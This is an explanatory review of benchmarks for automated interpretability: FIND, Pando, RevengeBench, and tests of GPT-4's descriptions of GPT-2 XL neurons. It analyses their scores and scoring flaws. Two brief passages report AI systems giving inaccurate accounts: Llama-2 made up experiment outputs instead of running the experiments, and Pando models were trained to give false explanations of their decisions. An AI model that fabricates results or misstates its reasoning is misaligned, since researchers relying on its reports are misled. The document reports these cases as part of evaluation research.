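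The evaluator is another copy of Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned on 30,000 examples. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly 95.6% of the time for strings, 98.1% for concepts and 99.8% for relations, which was better than GPT-4 did. Its training examples covered every string function and synthetic module in the benchmark, so these figures may overstate its accuracy. More reassuringly, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with those of people doing the same task. That comparison used GPT-4's descriptions of 25 functions of each kind, with three people answering each question.

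The evaluator's choices agree with people's, but the three-way test still can't reliably detect a description that is too broad. If the planted concept is road transport and the description is "transportation", the evaluator will pick the road word unless one of the two alternatives also involves transport. The benchmark has a few such concepts, including air transport, rail transport and airports, but most random pairs of alternatives contain none of them.

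Schwettmann and colleagues nonetheless found this method more sensitive than asking a language model whether two descriptions agree. GPT-4 judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with an exception for South America. The embedding scores on OpenAI's puzzles probably have a similar weakness.

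### Two investigations by GPT-4

The paper prints in full two runs with GPT-4 as the agent, which show how the tests and the scoring work together. The first is on the road transport neuron.

GPT-4 first tested six everyday words: cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. The neuron returned 0.978 for "car" and almost zero for the other five. GPT-4 then tried four emotion words along with "bicycle" and "airplane". The neuron returned 0.415 for "bicycle" and 0.001 for "airplane". GPT-4 proposed that the neuron responds to transport and tested eight more words, including several vehicles. The neuron returned 0.976 for "bus", 0.129 for "train" and 0.0004 for "boat". In the last round, it returned 0.952 for "motorcycle", 0.535 for "scooter" and about 0.001 each for "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship".

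After testing 25 words, GPT-4 answered that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles, with low values for unrelated words and other forms of transport. This is a good answer. Testing boats and aircraft in the later rounds ruled out the broader description "transport", which top-activating examples alone might not have done.

The description is still a little off. Trains are ground vehicles, but the neuron barely responded to "train". GPT-4's answer mentions neither "train" nor "bicycle", the two words whose scores fit least well. GPT-4 also never tried a word such as "motorway" or "driver", which belongs to road transport without being a vehicle, so "vehicles" is a guess that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. This description would very likely pass the three-way choice anyway. GPT-4 was lucky that "car" was among its first six words.

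The second run is on a numeric function:

$$f(x) = -4.5\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x - 5.7)\Big) + 5.2$$

The function $\tanh$ is a smooth step, so $f$ stays at 9.7 for most of the range, drops steeply around $x = 5.7$, and stays at 0.7 after that. GPT-4 tested the ends and the middle, found 9.7 at 0 and 0.7 at 50, and concluded that a threshold lay between −50 and 50. It then tested every whole number in that interval with a single command and found the step, where the output fell from 8.05 at 5 to 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

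GPT-4 had the right data but misread it. It described $f$ as 9.7 up to −6, falling with some noise between −6 and 0, and 0.7 above 0. The function has no noise, and the step is above 0. GPT-4's code returns 0.7 at $x = 0$, where its first experiment had returned 9.69995.

The code in this answer computes $9.7 - 9\big(\tfrac{x+6}{6}\big)^2$ between −6 and 0 and is flat on either side.

1. Below −6, the code and the function agree, so the error is practically zero.
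2. Between −6 and 0, the function is still at 9.7 while the code falls to 0.7. The squared gap, added up over this stretch, is $81 \times 6/5 = 97.2$.
3. Above 0, the code returns 0.7, but the function stays high until its step near 5.7. The squared gap there adds up to about 424.
4. The total is about 521. The squared function, added up over the whole range from −128 to 128, comes to about 12,600.

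The normalised error is therefore $521/12{,}600$, or about 0.04, well under 0.1, so the answer passes. The error is small because the function is large over half the range and the mistake affects only about 12 of 256 units. By the same calculation, code with a sharp step between the two correct levels would pass with the step anywhere from about −10 to 22.

Whether this should count as a success depends on what the description is for. It is good enough for someone who wants the general shape of the function, but not for someone who needs the value at $x = 3$, where it gives 0.7 instead of about 9.7. Schwettmann and colleagues cite this run as an example of good experiments that led to an inaccurate answer.

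### GPT-4's results by category

Schwettmann and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. For the functions that Vicuna acts out, they compared three settings. In the first, the agent chose all of its own inputs. In the second, which imitates MILAN, the describer saw the outputs for ten fixed words and wrote its answer without any experiments. In the third, the agent was given the same ten words and could then experiment. GPT-4 scored as follows.

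| Function and form of answer | Agent alone | Fixed examples | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 0.33 | | |
| Strings, code | 0.23 | | |
| Strings, description | 0.82 | | |
| Concepts (entities), description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations, description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The code rows and the description rows use different scales. A describer that learns nothing scores 0 on string code but about 0.33 on a three-way choice. If every description were either perfect or useless, we could correct a score $s$ for guessing with $(s - \tfrac13)/\tfrac23$. GPT-4's 0.56 on concepts would then become 0.34, its 0.78 on relations 0.67, and its 0.82 on strings 0.73. The assumption is crude, since many descriptions are partly right, but the correction shows that a score of 0.56 does not mean GPT-4 identified 56% of the neurons.

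Guessing does not explain the whole gap between string code and string descriptions, because 0.73 is still far above 0.23. A partly correct description can also pass the three-way choice, whereas code must match the output exactly. If GPT-4 describes the "flppa" function as "reverses the word", the evaluator can easily pick the right example, because a reversed word stands out next to a capitalised one. Code that only reverses the word will return "elppa" and fail.

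The other models did worse as agents in every category. GPT-3.5 scored 0.12 on numeric code, 0.66 on string descriptions and 0.39 on concepts. Both Llama-2 models were at or near chance on strings and concepts, partly because they often didn't run the experiments. In one printed example, Llama-2 was supposed to investigate a neuron for journalism. It made up outputs for "dog", "tree", "car" and "house" and concluded that the neuron was selective for physical objects. GPT-4 averaged 4.1 rounds of experiments per function, GPT-3.5 2.1, and the Llama-2 models 1.4.

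### Where the 48% comes from

The best-known figure from this work is 48%, the share of functions that Schwettmann and colleagues say their top-performing method fails to describe adequately. Gordon (2024) rounds this to "almost half" in an article for MIT, *AI agents help explain other AI systems*.

It is hard to get 48% from the scores that the paper reports. The number implies a success rate of 52%, and the paper doesn't explain the averaging. These are the natural ways to average GPT-4's scores as an agent working alone:

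| Averaging method | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| All five scores, equal weight | 54% | 46% |
| Four function types, equal weight, strings by code | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Every function equal, strings by code | 32% | 68% |
| Every function equal, strings by description | 58% | 42% |

None of them gives 52% success. The second comes to 47.5%, which rounds to 48%, so the team may have reported a success rate as a failure rate. Or they may have counted passes and failures function by function, which can't be reproduced from the averages in the table. In the paper's printed examples, a description fails if its three-way score is below 0.33, which would be a lenient way of counting.

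The overall rate depends mostly on how we weight the categories. FIND has 2,000 numeric and string functions and only 275 that resemble neurons, so an average over all functions mostly measures whether a describer can reconstruct formulas and string operations. The concept and relation scores are more relevant to neuron descriptions.

### Fixed examples against self-chosen experiments

On concepts, GPT-4 scored 0.89 with ten fixed examples and 0.56 with experiments it chose itself. GPT-3.5 gained even more from the fixed examples, rising from 0.39 to 0.81. The paper calls GPT-4's 33-point gain "a small improvement", which understates it.

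The agents did badly because of the words they tried first. Schwettmann and colleagues observed that they tend to start with simple ones, such as "apple", "dog" and "car". This works for road transport, but not for narrow concepts such as arachnids or the New York Times. The planted neuron for cryptocurrencies averages 0.001 on unrelated words, so an agent that tries twenty household words sees only values near zero, which don't indicate what to try next. The agent has to find a related word by chance before it can start to reason, and GPT-4 usually stopped after about four rounds.

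The fixed examples remove this difficulty. Two of the ten words, chosen by people, are related to the concept, so a describer sees two high values and eight low ones and only has to work out what the two words have in common. With the examples and the ability to experiment, GPT-3.5, the weaker model, scored nearly as well as GPT-4 on concepts (0.88 against 0.89). This suggests that the hard part of these functions was finding a word that activates the neuron, and that GPT-4's advantage as an agent came largely from searching better.

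A describer of real neurons rarely has this problem, because top-activating examples supply the starting point. But those examples are messier than two well-chosen words, so the 0.89 for fixed examples is probably optimistic. MAIA, which members of the same team built later, combines the two approaches.

When GPT-4 could run experiments after seeing examples, its score on relations rose from 0.74 to 0.92, but its score on concepts stayed at 0.89. One plausible reason is that a pair of facts can fit several rules. If a function returns "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, it might return the capital or the largest city, and an agent can find out which by trying Australia. For a concept neuron, two related words are often enough to choose the right answer from three options.

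For GPT-4, examples alone gave a gain only on concepts. On relations, the agent working alone scored 0.78 and the fixed examples 0.74, a difference that means little with 75 functions. On concepts, an agent without examples did much worse than the non-interactive method with all four models, so the results don't support a general claim that agents do better than older methods. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote in the NeurIPS version of *FIND* that the agent outperforms non-interactive methods, which is true of GPT-4 on relations, especially when the agent also has examples.

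### Why agents missed the exceptions

Agents had more trouble finding exceptions than finding the main rule. For the relations with a damaged region, Schwettmann and colleagues report that the agents failed to find the exception "in almost all cases". The description of a capitals function that excluded South America was very similar to that of one that included it.

They attribute this to limited sampling, as does Tamar Rott Shaham in her comments to Gordon. This is plausible for small exceptions. For example, South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tests ten countries at random has about a 47% chance of trying at least one of them, and it would need to test nearly fifty to reach 95%.

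Too little sampling is a less complete explanation for missing larger exceptions. Asia has about a quarter of the world's countries, so ten chosen at random would include at least one Asian country about 94% of the time. Agents that missed this exception must have tried very few countries, tried mostly countries outside Asia, or seen "undefined" and not followed it up.

Sampling also took few commands. In the $\tanh$ run, GPT-4 tested 101 whole numbers with one command. Three commands of that size would cover every whole number from −128 to 128 and hit every corrupted strip, since the narrowest is 5 units wide.

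The instructions may have contributed. The prompt for numeric functions tells the agent that the function may behave differently in some interval, and to report where that interval is. But it also sets the goal as "a good simple description of f(x) that explains most of the function behavior". An agent that finds a rule covering 95% of the inputs has met that goal and has little reason to keep looking.

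The scoring also gives little reason to keep testing. When a relation has an exception, only two of the ten test cases come from the damaged region. A describer that identifies every main rule but never finds an exception would get full marks on the 25 plain relations. On the 50 with exceptions, it would get eight cases right and each of the other two right by luck one time in three, for a score of about 0.87. Its average over all 75 would be 0.91. GPT-4's best result on relations was 0.92, which it could have reached while finding almost no exceptions.

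The true ceiling for such a describer may be even higher. Schwettmann and colleagues noticed that relations with exceptions scored slightly better than plain ones, which they thought was because the test is lenient toward vague descriptions. An evaluator given the description "maps countries to capitals" may well choose "Peru gives undefined" over "ruby gives red" because Peru is a country.

The concept score allows a similar calculation. Of the 200 concept neurons, 60 respond to either of two concepts. Suppose a describer gets the other neurons right but finds only one concept in each pair. If the test words divide evenly between the two concepts, it scores about 0.67 on the pairs and 0.90 overall. GPT-4's best score was 0.89, which is too low to establish that it handled the pairs. It may not have missed half of every pair, since it surely made other mistakes as well.

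A benchmark for finding exceptions would need more test cases from the damaged regions, and Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding them. They also suggest checking directly whether the describer located the damaged part, which the required answer format already allows.

### Limits of the benchmark and the age of its results

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient, capabilities" for automated interpretation. They say that the ultimate test is whether a method yields useful insights about real models, and that FIND doesn't evaluate this.

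FIND also doesn't test how a network uses a neuron. Its planted neurons aren't part of a larger network, so an interchange intervention would have nothing to act on. Schwettmann and colleagues note the related limit that FIND treats every function as a black box, while most interpretability work looks inside the network. They hoped to extend FIND to functions whose internal steps a describer could inspect and label.

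All the scores come from models available in 2023. Current models are far better at planning experiments and writing code, so GPT-4's 0.33 on numeric code is a poor guide to how an agent would score now. Researchers still cite FIND, for example in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), but there is no known rerun of the benchmark with a 2025 or 2026 model. Better models could also quickly approach the top of the current scale, because a describer can get about 0.9 on concepts and relations without finding the exceptions or the second concept in a pair. Evidence about current agents has to come from newer tests with hidden rules, such as Pando and RevengeBench.

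## Pando and RevengeBench: recovering hidden rules with 2026 agents

FIND's planted functions are scripts that run outside any network, and an agent can test them on any input. Two benchmarks from 2026 each change one of these properties. Pando trains hidden rules into small language models, so that tools for looking inside a network can be used to find them. RevengeBench hides a program that plays a game, and the agent can influence it only by writing opponents for it. Neither benchmark involves describing a single neuron, but both are relevant because they test whether newer models can work out a rule with several conditions from limited evidence, which the 2023 agents did badly.

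### Decision trees trained into a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models read a sentence that gives ten facts about a car, such as its brand, price and condition, and answer whether to buy it. Five of these facts, or fields, are numbers, and five have two possible values, such as new or used. Other models choose films or judge whether a request violates a policy.

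Each rule is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final yes or no. A tree of depth 1 uses a single field, as in "buy if the car is used". The deepest trees use four fields and have 16 paths. Each model was trained on 100,000 examples of its own random tree, and the team kept only models that matched their tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

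The rule is in the weights, so the input contains only the car. Writing the rule in the prompt, as FIND does when it tells Vicuna which concept to respond to, would have been easier, but an interpretability tool could then succeed just by reading the rule back from the activations. Putting the rule in the weights is also closer to how a real neuron works, since its function comes from training.

A describer could also ask the model for its rule. If the model answers correctly, a tool that seems to reveal the rule may be no better than asking. To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to follow each decision with a true explanation, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give a false explanation, taken from a different tree that shares no fields with the real rule. The rest learned only to answer yes or no. The team gets an explanation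 by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

The team also proves a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

$D$ is a list of example decisions, $V$ is the model's explanation, $W$ is the tool's output, $X$ is a new input and $Y$ is the model's decision on it. $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, and $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ beyond $D$, $V$ and $X$. A tool that reveals nothing more can't help an ideal predictor, but it can still help a real one by drawing attention to something in the examples. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the tool found hidden information.

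### Which tools beat the baseline

For each model, GPT-5.1 receives ten random inputs with the model's decisions and writes the rule in English. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 new inputs, and the score is how often its predictions match the model's decisions. The paper calls this system an agent, but it can't choose its own inputs and only describes a rule from fixed examples.

The baseline sees only the ten decisions. Other versions also get the output of one tool for the same ten inputs:

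- gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would shift the model between yes and no;
- relevance patching (RelP), a variant of gradients with modified rules for tracing influence back through the network;
- SAE features that influence the decision, each with an automatically written description;
- the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they would predict;
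- circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another on the way to the answer.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over all depths and scenarios. Guessing would score about 50.

| Extra evidence | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
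| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The model's own explanation was the best evidence when it was true, raising accuracy by almost nine points. The gain might have been larger if the team had allowed more than ten tokens, which is too few to state three or four conditions. False explanations lowered accuracy by only two points, perhaps because GPT-5.1 could check them against the ten decisions.

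Only the two gradient-based tools reliably helped when the explanations were missing or false. RelP added 4.7 points when they were missing and 3.7 when they were false, and plain gradients added 2.9 and 2.6. Each average has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

These gains look less impressive next to the tree search, which came within 0.2 points of RelP on models with false explanations without looking inside the model. The search generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten decisions and lets the rest vote. It benefits from the built-in assumption that the rule is a decision tree, but its score still shows that GPT-5.1 missed some of the information in the ten examples.

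RelP's advantage is clearer in naming the right fields. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the describer names. On models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, the tree search 68.0% and the baseline 61.6%.

The SAE result bears most directly on neuron and feature descriptions, because it shows the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses. In one model that makes decisions about cars, where the hidden rule depends on condition, the tools found features with descriptions such as "describing condition" and "references to the BMW brand and its products". These features fire because the sentence mentions the condition and the brand, whether or not the rule depends on either. When the team tested whether each tool's scores could separate fields in the rule from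 fields outside it, the SAE features did no better than chance. Gradients did much better because they measure each field's effect on the decision.

This does not show that the descriptions were wrong, because the SAEs come from the model before it learned the rule, and their dictionary may have no feature for the new decision. Zhong and colleagues also tried mixing general text into the training, partly to keep the model closer to the one the SAEs came from, but the SAE tools still scored near the baseline.

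The team also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for a better describer. It tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, and the best one beat RelP by one to two points, mostly within the margin of error. Claude Code found early on that the same variant could score 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next, so it switched to larger tests.

### Fields that the describers missed

Accuracy fell steeply as the trees got deeper. On models without explanations, the baseline scored 94% at depth 1, 84% at depth 2, 65% at depth 3 and 57% at depth 4. RelP reached only 61% at depth 4.

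Ten random examples aren't enough to determine the deepest rules. If the 16 paths of a depth-4 tree are equally likely, ten examples miss 8.4 of them on average. A describer that knew all the fields and thresholds but had to guess the answers on unseen paths would score about 74%. That is well above 61%, so the describers' own mistakes matter too.

Their typical mistake was to leave fields out. At depth 4, 81% of the fields the RelP version named were in the rule, but it named only 46% of the rule's fields, fewer than two of four. The baseline's figures were 50% and 28%.

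The paper prints one such mistake by the best variant from Claude Code's search. The rule used a car's colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1 answered that the model outputs yes if and only if the car is white and has front-wheel drive. This left out horsepower, although the tool had ranked it second of the ten fields and one of the suggested rules used it. The answer scored 75%.

The paper attributes the omission to the prompt used in this case, which included the instruction to "start simple" and add conditions only if needed. The standard prompt also asks for a concise rule and says to use Occam's Razor. FIND's prompt for numeric functions had a similar problem. Preferring simple rules is sensible with only ten examples, but it makes a describer likely to drop a condition that affects only some cases.

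### Whether the trained models are a fair test

Zhong and colleagues argue that if tools fail in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to succeed on harder problems in real models. This assumes that planted rules are easier to find than rules learned in ordinary training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 small models with harmless planted habits, such as favouring Italian food. They closely matched the models that shared a habit on how often it appeared. How easily tools could find the habit still depended strongly on the training method, and the most realistic method often made it harder to find.

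The logit lens may be an exception. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested 80 of Pando's car models and found that training had damaged them, leaving them at about 86% of the original model's level on a test of chat quality. When the team retrained models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, most of the lost quality came back. The logit lens also tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models that regained the most general ability. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the damage could partly explain the logit lens's poor result on Pando. Pando's ranking of tools may therefore not hold for models trained another way.

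### RevengeBench: reconstructing a program from its play

The hidden rules in *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) are 75 game-playing programs, 15 for each of five games. They are the strongest programs from CodeClash, an earlier contest in which language models competed by writing code to play these games. Typical program length ranges from 74 to 234 lines depending on the game, so the rules are far more complex than a Pando tree.

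The agent has to write a program that makes the same moves. It works in five rounds.

1. It receives records of the hidden program playing 20 opponents, with a list of positions where its own current program would have moved differently.
2. It can write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, and see how the hidden program plays against them.
3. It edits its program, with at most 30 commands per round for everything it does.

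Unlike in FIND, the agent can't directly submit inputs to test. In BattleSnake, for example, each program steers a snake around a shared board. GPT-5 hypothesized that the hidden program steers its snake to the nearest food, and tried to determine which way the snake turns when two moves bring it equally close. To do so, it had to look for such a position in the records or write an opponent that would bring one about. GPT-5 concluded that the snake avoids unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves in a tie.

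To score an attempt, Rahmani and colleagues run both programs on the same positions and average the difference between their moves, from 0 for identical to 1. In poker, a slightly different bet counts as a small difference and folding instead of betting as a large one. The recovery rate is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

where $D_0$ is the distance for the simple program that the agent starts with and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest distance it reaches in any round. If the starting program differs on half of the moves in BattleSnake and the best attempt on 14%, the recovery rate is 72%.

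The rate is somewhat generous because it uses each attempt's best round, not its last. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of attempts ended with a worse program than an earlier round had produced.

| Model | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high effort, in OpenAI's Codex tool | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro | between 52% and 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% |
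| Grok-4.1-fast | 47% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 34% |

All models except the one in the top row used the same minimal tool, which gives the agent only a command line. Switching GPT-5.5 to Codex and raising its reasoning effort cut the average distance from 0.15 to 0.08, so the headline range of 34% to 72% partly reflects the setup.

Complete recovery was rare. In the main comparison, no model closed 99% of the distance on more than seven of the 75 programs. In RoboCode, a tank game, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B ended with distances of 0.16 to 0.19. Picking five other programs at random and keeping the closest would have done better, with a distance of 0.10. In repeated runs with Gemma 4 31B, scores were fairly stable in BattleSnake and poker but varied a lot in the other three games, so small differences between models in those three mean little.

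### What probing added

Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probes. The models received the ordinary game records in both conditions, so the comparison shows what probing adds to observation. They report that probing reduced the distance in 16 of the 20 pairings of model and game, but their table of averages shows 12 reductions, three ties and five increases.

The average gain over all 20 pairings was 0.013 on the distance scale, about 1.3 times its standard error if we treat the pairings as independent. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained most, at 0.052, and improved in all five games. GPT-5 gained 0.013, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B gained almost nothing on average. GPT-5.4-mini's distance in BattleSnake rose from 0.21 to 0.32 with probes.

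The paper concludes that probing helps only agents strong enough to use it. General strength can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 gained less from probing than DeepSeek v4 Pro did, even though it recovered more overall. GPT-5 already did well from the records alone, so it had less room to improve.

The probes themselves are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. In BattleSnake, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoids walls and other snakes, so that games last longer and the hidden program encounters more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that stand still or do nothing, which show little beyond how the program behaves when unchallenged. Some models also wrote probes that crashed, which used up part of the budget without producing any information. Grok-4.1-fast and Gemma 4 31B had the highest failure rates.

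Even imperfect reconstructions were useful. Five models tried to write programs that could beat a hidden one. They won more often when they had its reconstructed code than when they had only the rules of the game, and more often still when they had the original code. The test used only the best-recovered programs, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a typical reconstruction.

### What changed since the 2023 agents

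FIND's scoring barely penalised missed exceptions, but Pando penalises missed conditions by checking directly which fields the answer leaves out. Pando also puts the planted function inside a network, so researchers can compare tools that examine the network's internals. However, it doesn't test how well the describer chooses inputs, which was the main skill FIND tested. Every input also includes the names of all ten fields, so the describer never has to discover which concepts might matter, as it would have to with a real neuron.

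RevengeBench still lets the agent experiment, but more realistically, because the agent can influence the hidden program only through play. Its programs also weren't written for the benchmark, so unlike planted functions, they aren't limited to what experimenters think of. But the agent answers in code and is scored only on matching moves. It could score well without being able to explain the program in a sentence, and mistakes in rare positions barely affect the score. FIND's numeric functions had the same weakness.

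The newer models made some different errors from the 2023 agents. Llama-2 often skipped its experiments and made up the results, whereas the RevengeBench agents ran many experiments. The models that issued the most commands hit the 30-command limit in about 70% of rounds, sometimes because the same analysis script kept crashing. In 44% of its runs, Grok-4.1-fast submitted a program that failed during scoring. Agents also replaced good hypotheses with worse ones, although GPT-5 noticed at least one such setback and traced it to its last edit.

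Agents still run weak experiments. A probe that does nothing is like the household words GPT-4 tried first in FIND, since both are easy to think of and reveal little about an unusual rule. Agents also still tend to settle for a rule that covers most cases, as GPT-5.1 did when it omitted horsepower.

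## Testing GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by observation and intervention

Unlike planted functions, the functions of GPT-2 XL's neurons are not known in advance. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of these neurons by treating each one as a set of predictions that could turn out false. They checked whether a neuron fires on the text its description names, and whether changing neurons changes GPT-2 XL's output as the descriptions imply. These questions need separate tests because a network can encode information it doesn't use, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) had already shown in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. The descriptions did poorly on the observational test, even though it covered only GPT-4's highest-scoring ones, and did worse on the intervention test, which covered a wider set.

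### From a description to test sentences

A description picks out infinitely many strings, so any test has to use a finite sample. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000" and "2001", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of naming those years. The description also doesn't specify whether "between" includes the end years, so the team had to choose, and included both.

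About 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.6%, have a description with a simulation score of at least 0.8. The team randomly chose 300 of these neurons and built two sets of sentences for each.

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. The neuron should fire on all of them.
2. The team searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fits the description. If the description is complete, they all should.

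The team then checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives tokens and has no direct access to their letters. The team therefore used a pattern-matching program for descriptions that involve spelling. They also removed ambiguous sentences, in which a word fits the description on one reading but not on another.

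### Precision, recall and F1 for 300 descriptions

Let $Q$ be the test strings for a neuron $a$, $[\![E]\!]$ the set of strings that its description $E$ picks out, and $T$ the test strings that both fit the description and make the neuron fire. Huang and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Precision} = \frac{|T|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!]\}|}, \qquad \mathrm{Recall} = \frac{|T|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

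Precision is the share of strings fitting the description on which the neuron fires, so it falls when a description is too broad. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers, so it falls when a description is too narrow. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low.

The 300 descriptions, which GPT-4 had graded as nearly perfect, averaged 0.64 on precision, 0.50 on recall and 0.56 on F1. A typical neuron failed to fire on more than a third of the strings that its description named, and half of the strings that made it fire did not match the description. The descriptions do contain information about their neurons, because pairing them with randomly chosen neurons gave an F1 of zero.

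F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. With 300 descriptions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, so the true correlation is probably close to zero. All 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the score could still be useful across all neurons. For example, a description that scores 0.2 may well be worse than one that scores 0.9. Between 0.8 and 1, though, a higher score gives no reason to trust a description more.

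The team treats any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response counts as much as a strong one. A higher threshold would lower precision and probably raise recall, since GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the strongest activations. Recall also depends on the mix of test sentences, so recall in ordinary text would differ from 0.50.

OpenAI's data contains an error that is probably too small to matter here. In a note added to its code in August 2023 and reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, OpenAI reported that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the activation function. In GPT-2 small, this changed activations by 0.009 at the median and 0.17 at the 99.9th percentile. Standard versions of the function are positive for the same inputs, so the error should seldom change whether a neuron counts as firing.

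Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions. They combined the neurons' activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum with a cut-off learned from extra sentences, to predict whether a string fits the description.

| Neurons combined | F1, chosen by GPT-4's descriptions | F1, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
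| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The advantage of the described neurons shrinks from 0.31 for one neuron to 0.04 for sixteen. The team attributes this to a small group already including most of the relevant neurons. Traces of common concepts may also be spread so widely over a layer that almost any sixteen neurons are enough for the probe. The last row is weak evidence for either view, because a probe that answered yes to every string would score 0.67 on a balanced test set.

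### What the neurons did instead

GPT-4 described one neuron as "days of the week". It fires on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a weekly music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about a day reserved for groceries. It also fires in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. GPT-4 described another neuron as "years, specifically four-digit years". It fires on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power, but not on "2003" in a sentence about re-entry. It also fires in a sentence about revamping a website.

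Some errors follow a pattern. Huang and colleagues found that a "days of the week" neuron consistently fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and that the days it misses don't follow "on". "Names that follow 'on'" might therefore be a more accurate description than "days of the week", though it can't be the whole rule if this is the neuron that fired on "every Wednesday evening". A describer could use this kind of error to improve its description, because the missing condition is an ordinary word next to the firing token.

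Other neurons also fire on the opposite of what the description names. The team inspected 100 descriptions whose neurons fired on text outside them and found at least six cases like this. A neuron for "the word 'below' and phrases related to it" fires on "above". For a neuron that GPT-4 had described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective. In one pair, winning the lottery is either a minor or a major turning point in a woman's life. The neuron's activations had similar distributions on the "minor" and "major" sentences, so it probably responds to the size or importance of a change, whether minor or major. GPT-4 never tested this because it only read excerpts. An agent that can write its own inputs could have found it with a single pair of sentences.

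In most of the cases, however, the extra firings had no clear relation to the description, although they formed coherent concepts of their own. Superposition predicts this pattern. Describing the first concept better would not fix the problem, because the description would have to list several concepts.

Descriptions of form, such as spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62). Identifying exactly which strings contain a certain prefix is easier than identifying which ones relate to technology.

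### Why a wrong description can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues show with a small calculation how a description can score above 0.8 and still do badly in their test. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and the describer writes "the years 2000 and 2001", half of what the description covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.50.

Of the ten excerpts behind a simulation score, the five with strong firings contain "2000", and the description predicts them correctly. The mistake can show only if "2001" turns up, and for that the score relies on the five random excerpts. If $n\%$ of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

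$$1 - (1 - n\%)^5 \approx 5n\%$$

For $n = 0.1$, meaning one excerpt in a thousand, this is $1 - 0.999^5 = 0.00499$. So in 199 cases out of 200, the random excerpts contain nothing that could count against the description. The scorer would need about 3,000 random excerpts per neuron to have a 95% chance of including "2001".

Even when "2001" does appear, the score falls only slightly. If a sample of 640 tokens has five equally strong firings on "2000", which the simulator predicts correctly, and one "2001", where it wrongly predicts a full-strength firing, the correlation is still 0.91. It would take three such mistakes to bring it below 0.8.

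The observational test avoids the problem by sampling test strings from the description instead of the corpus. About half of the strings for this neuron would be "2001", and the neuron would not activate on any of them.

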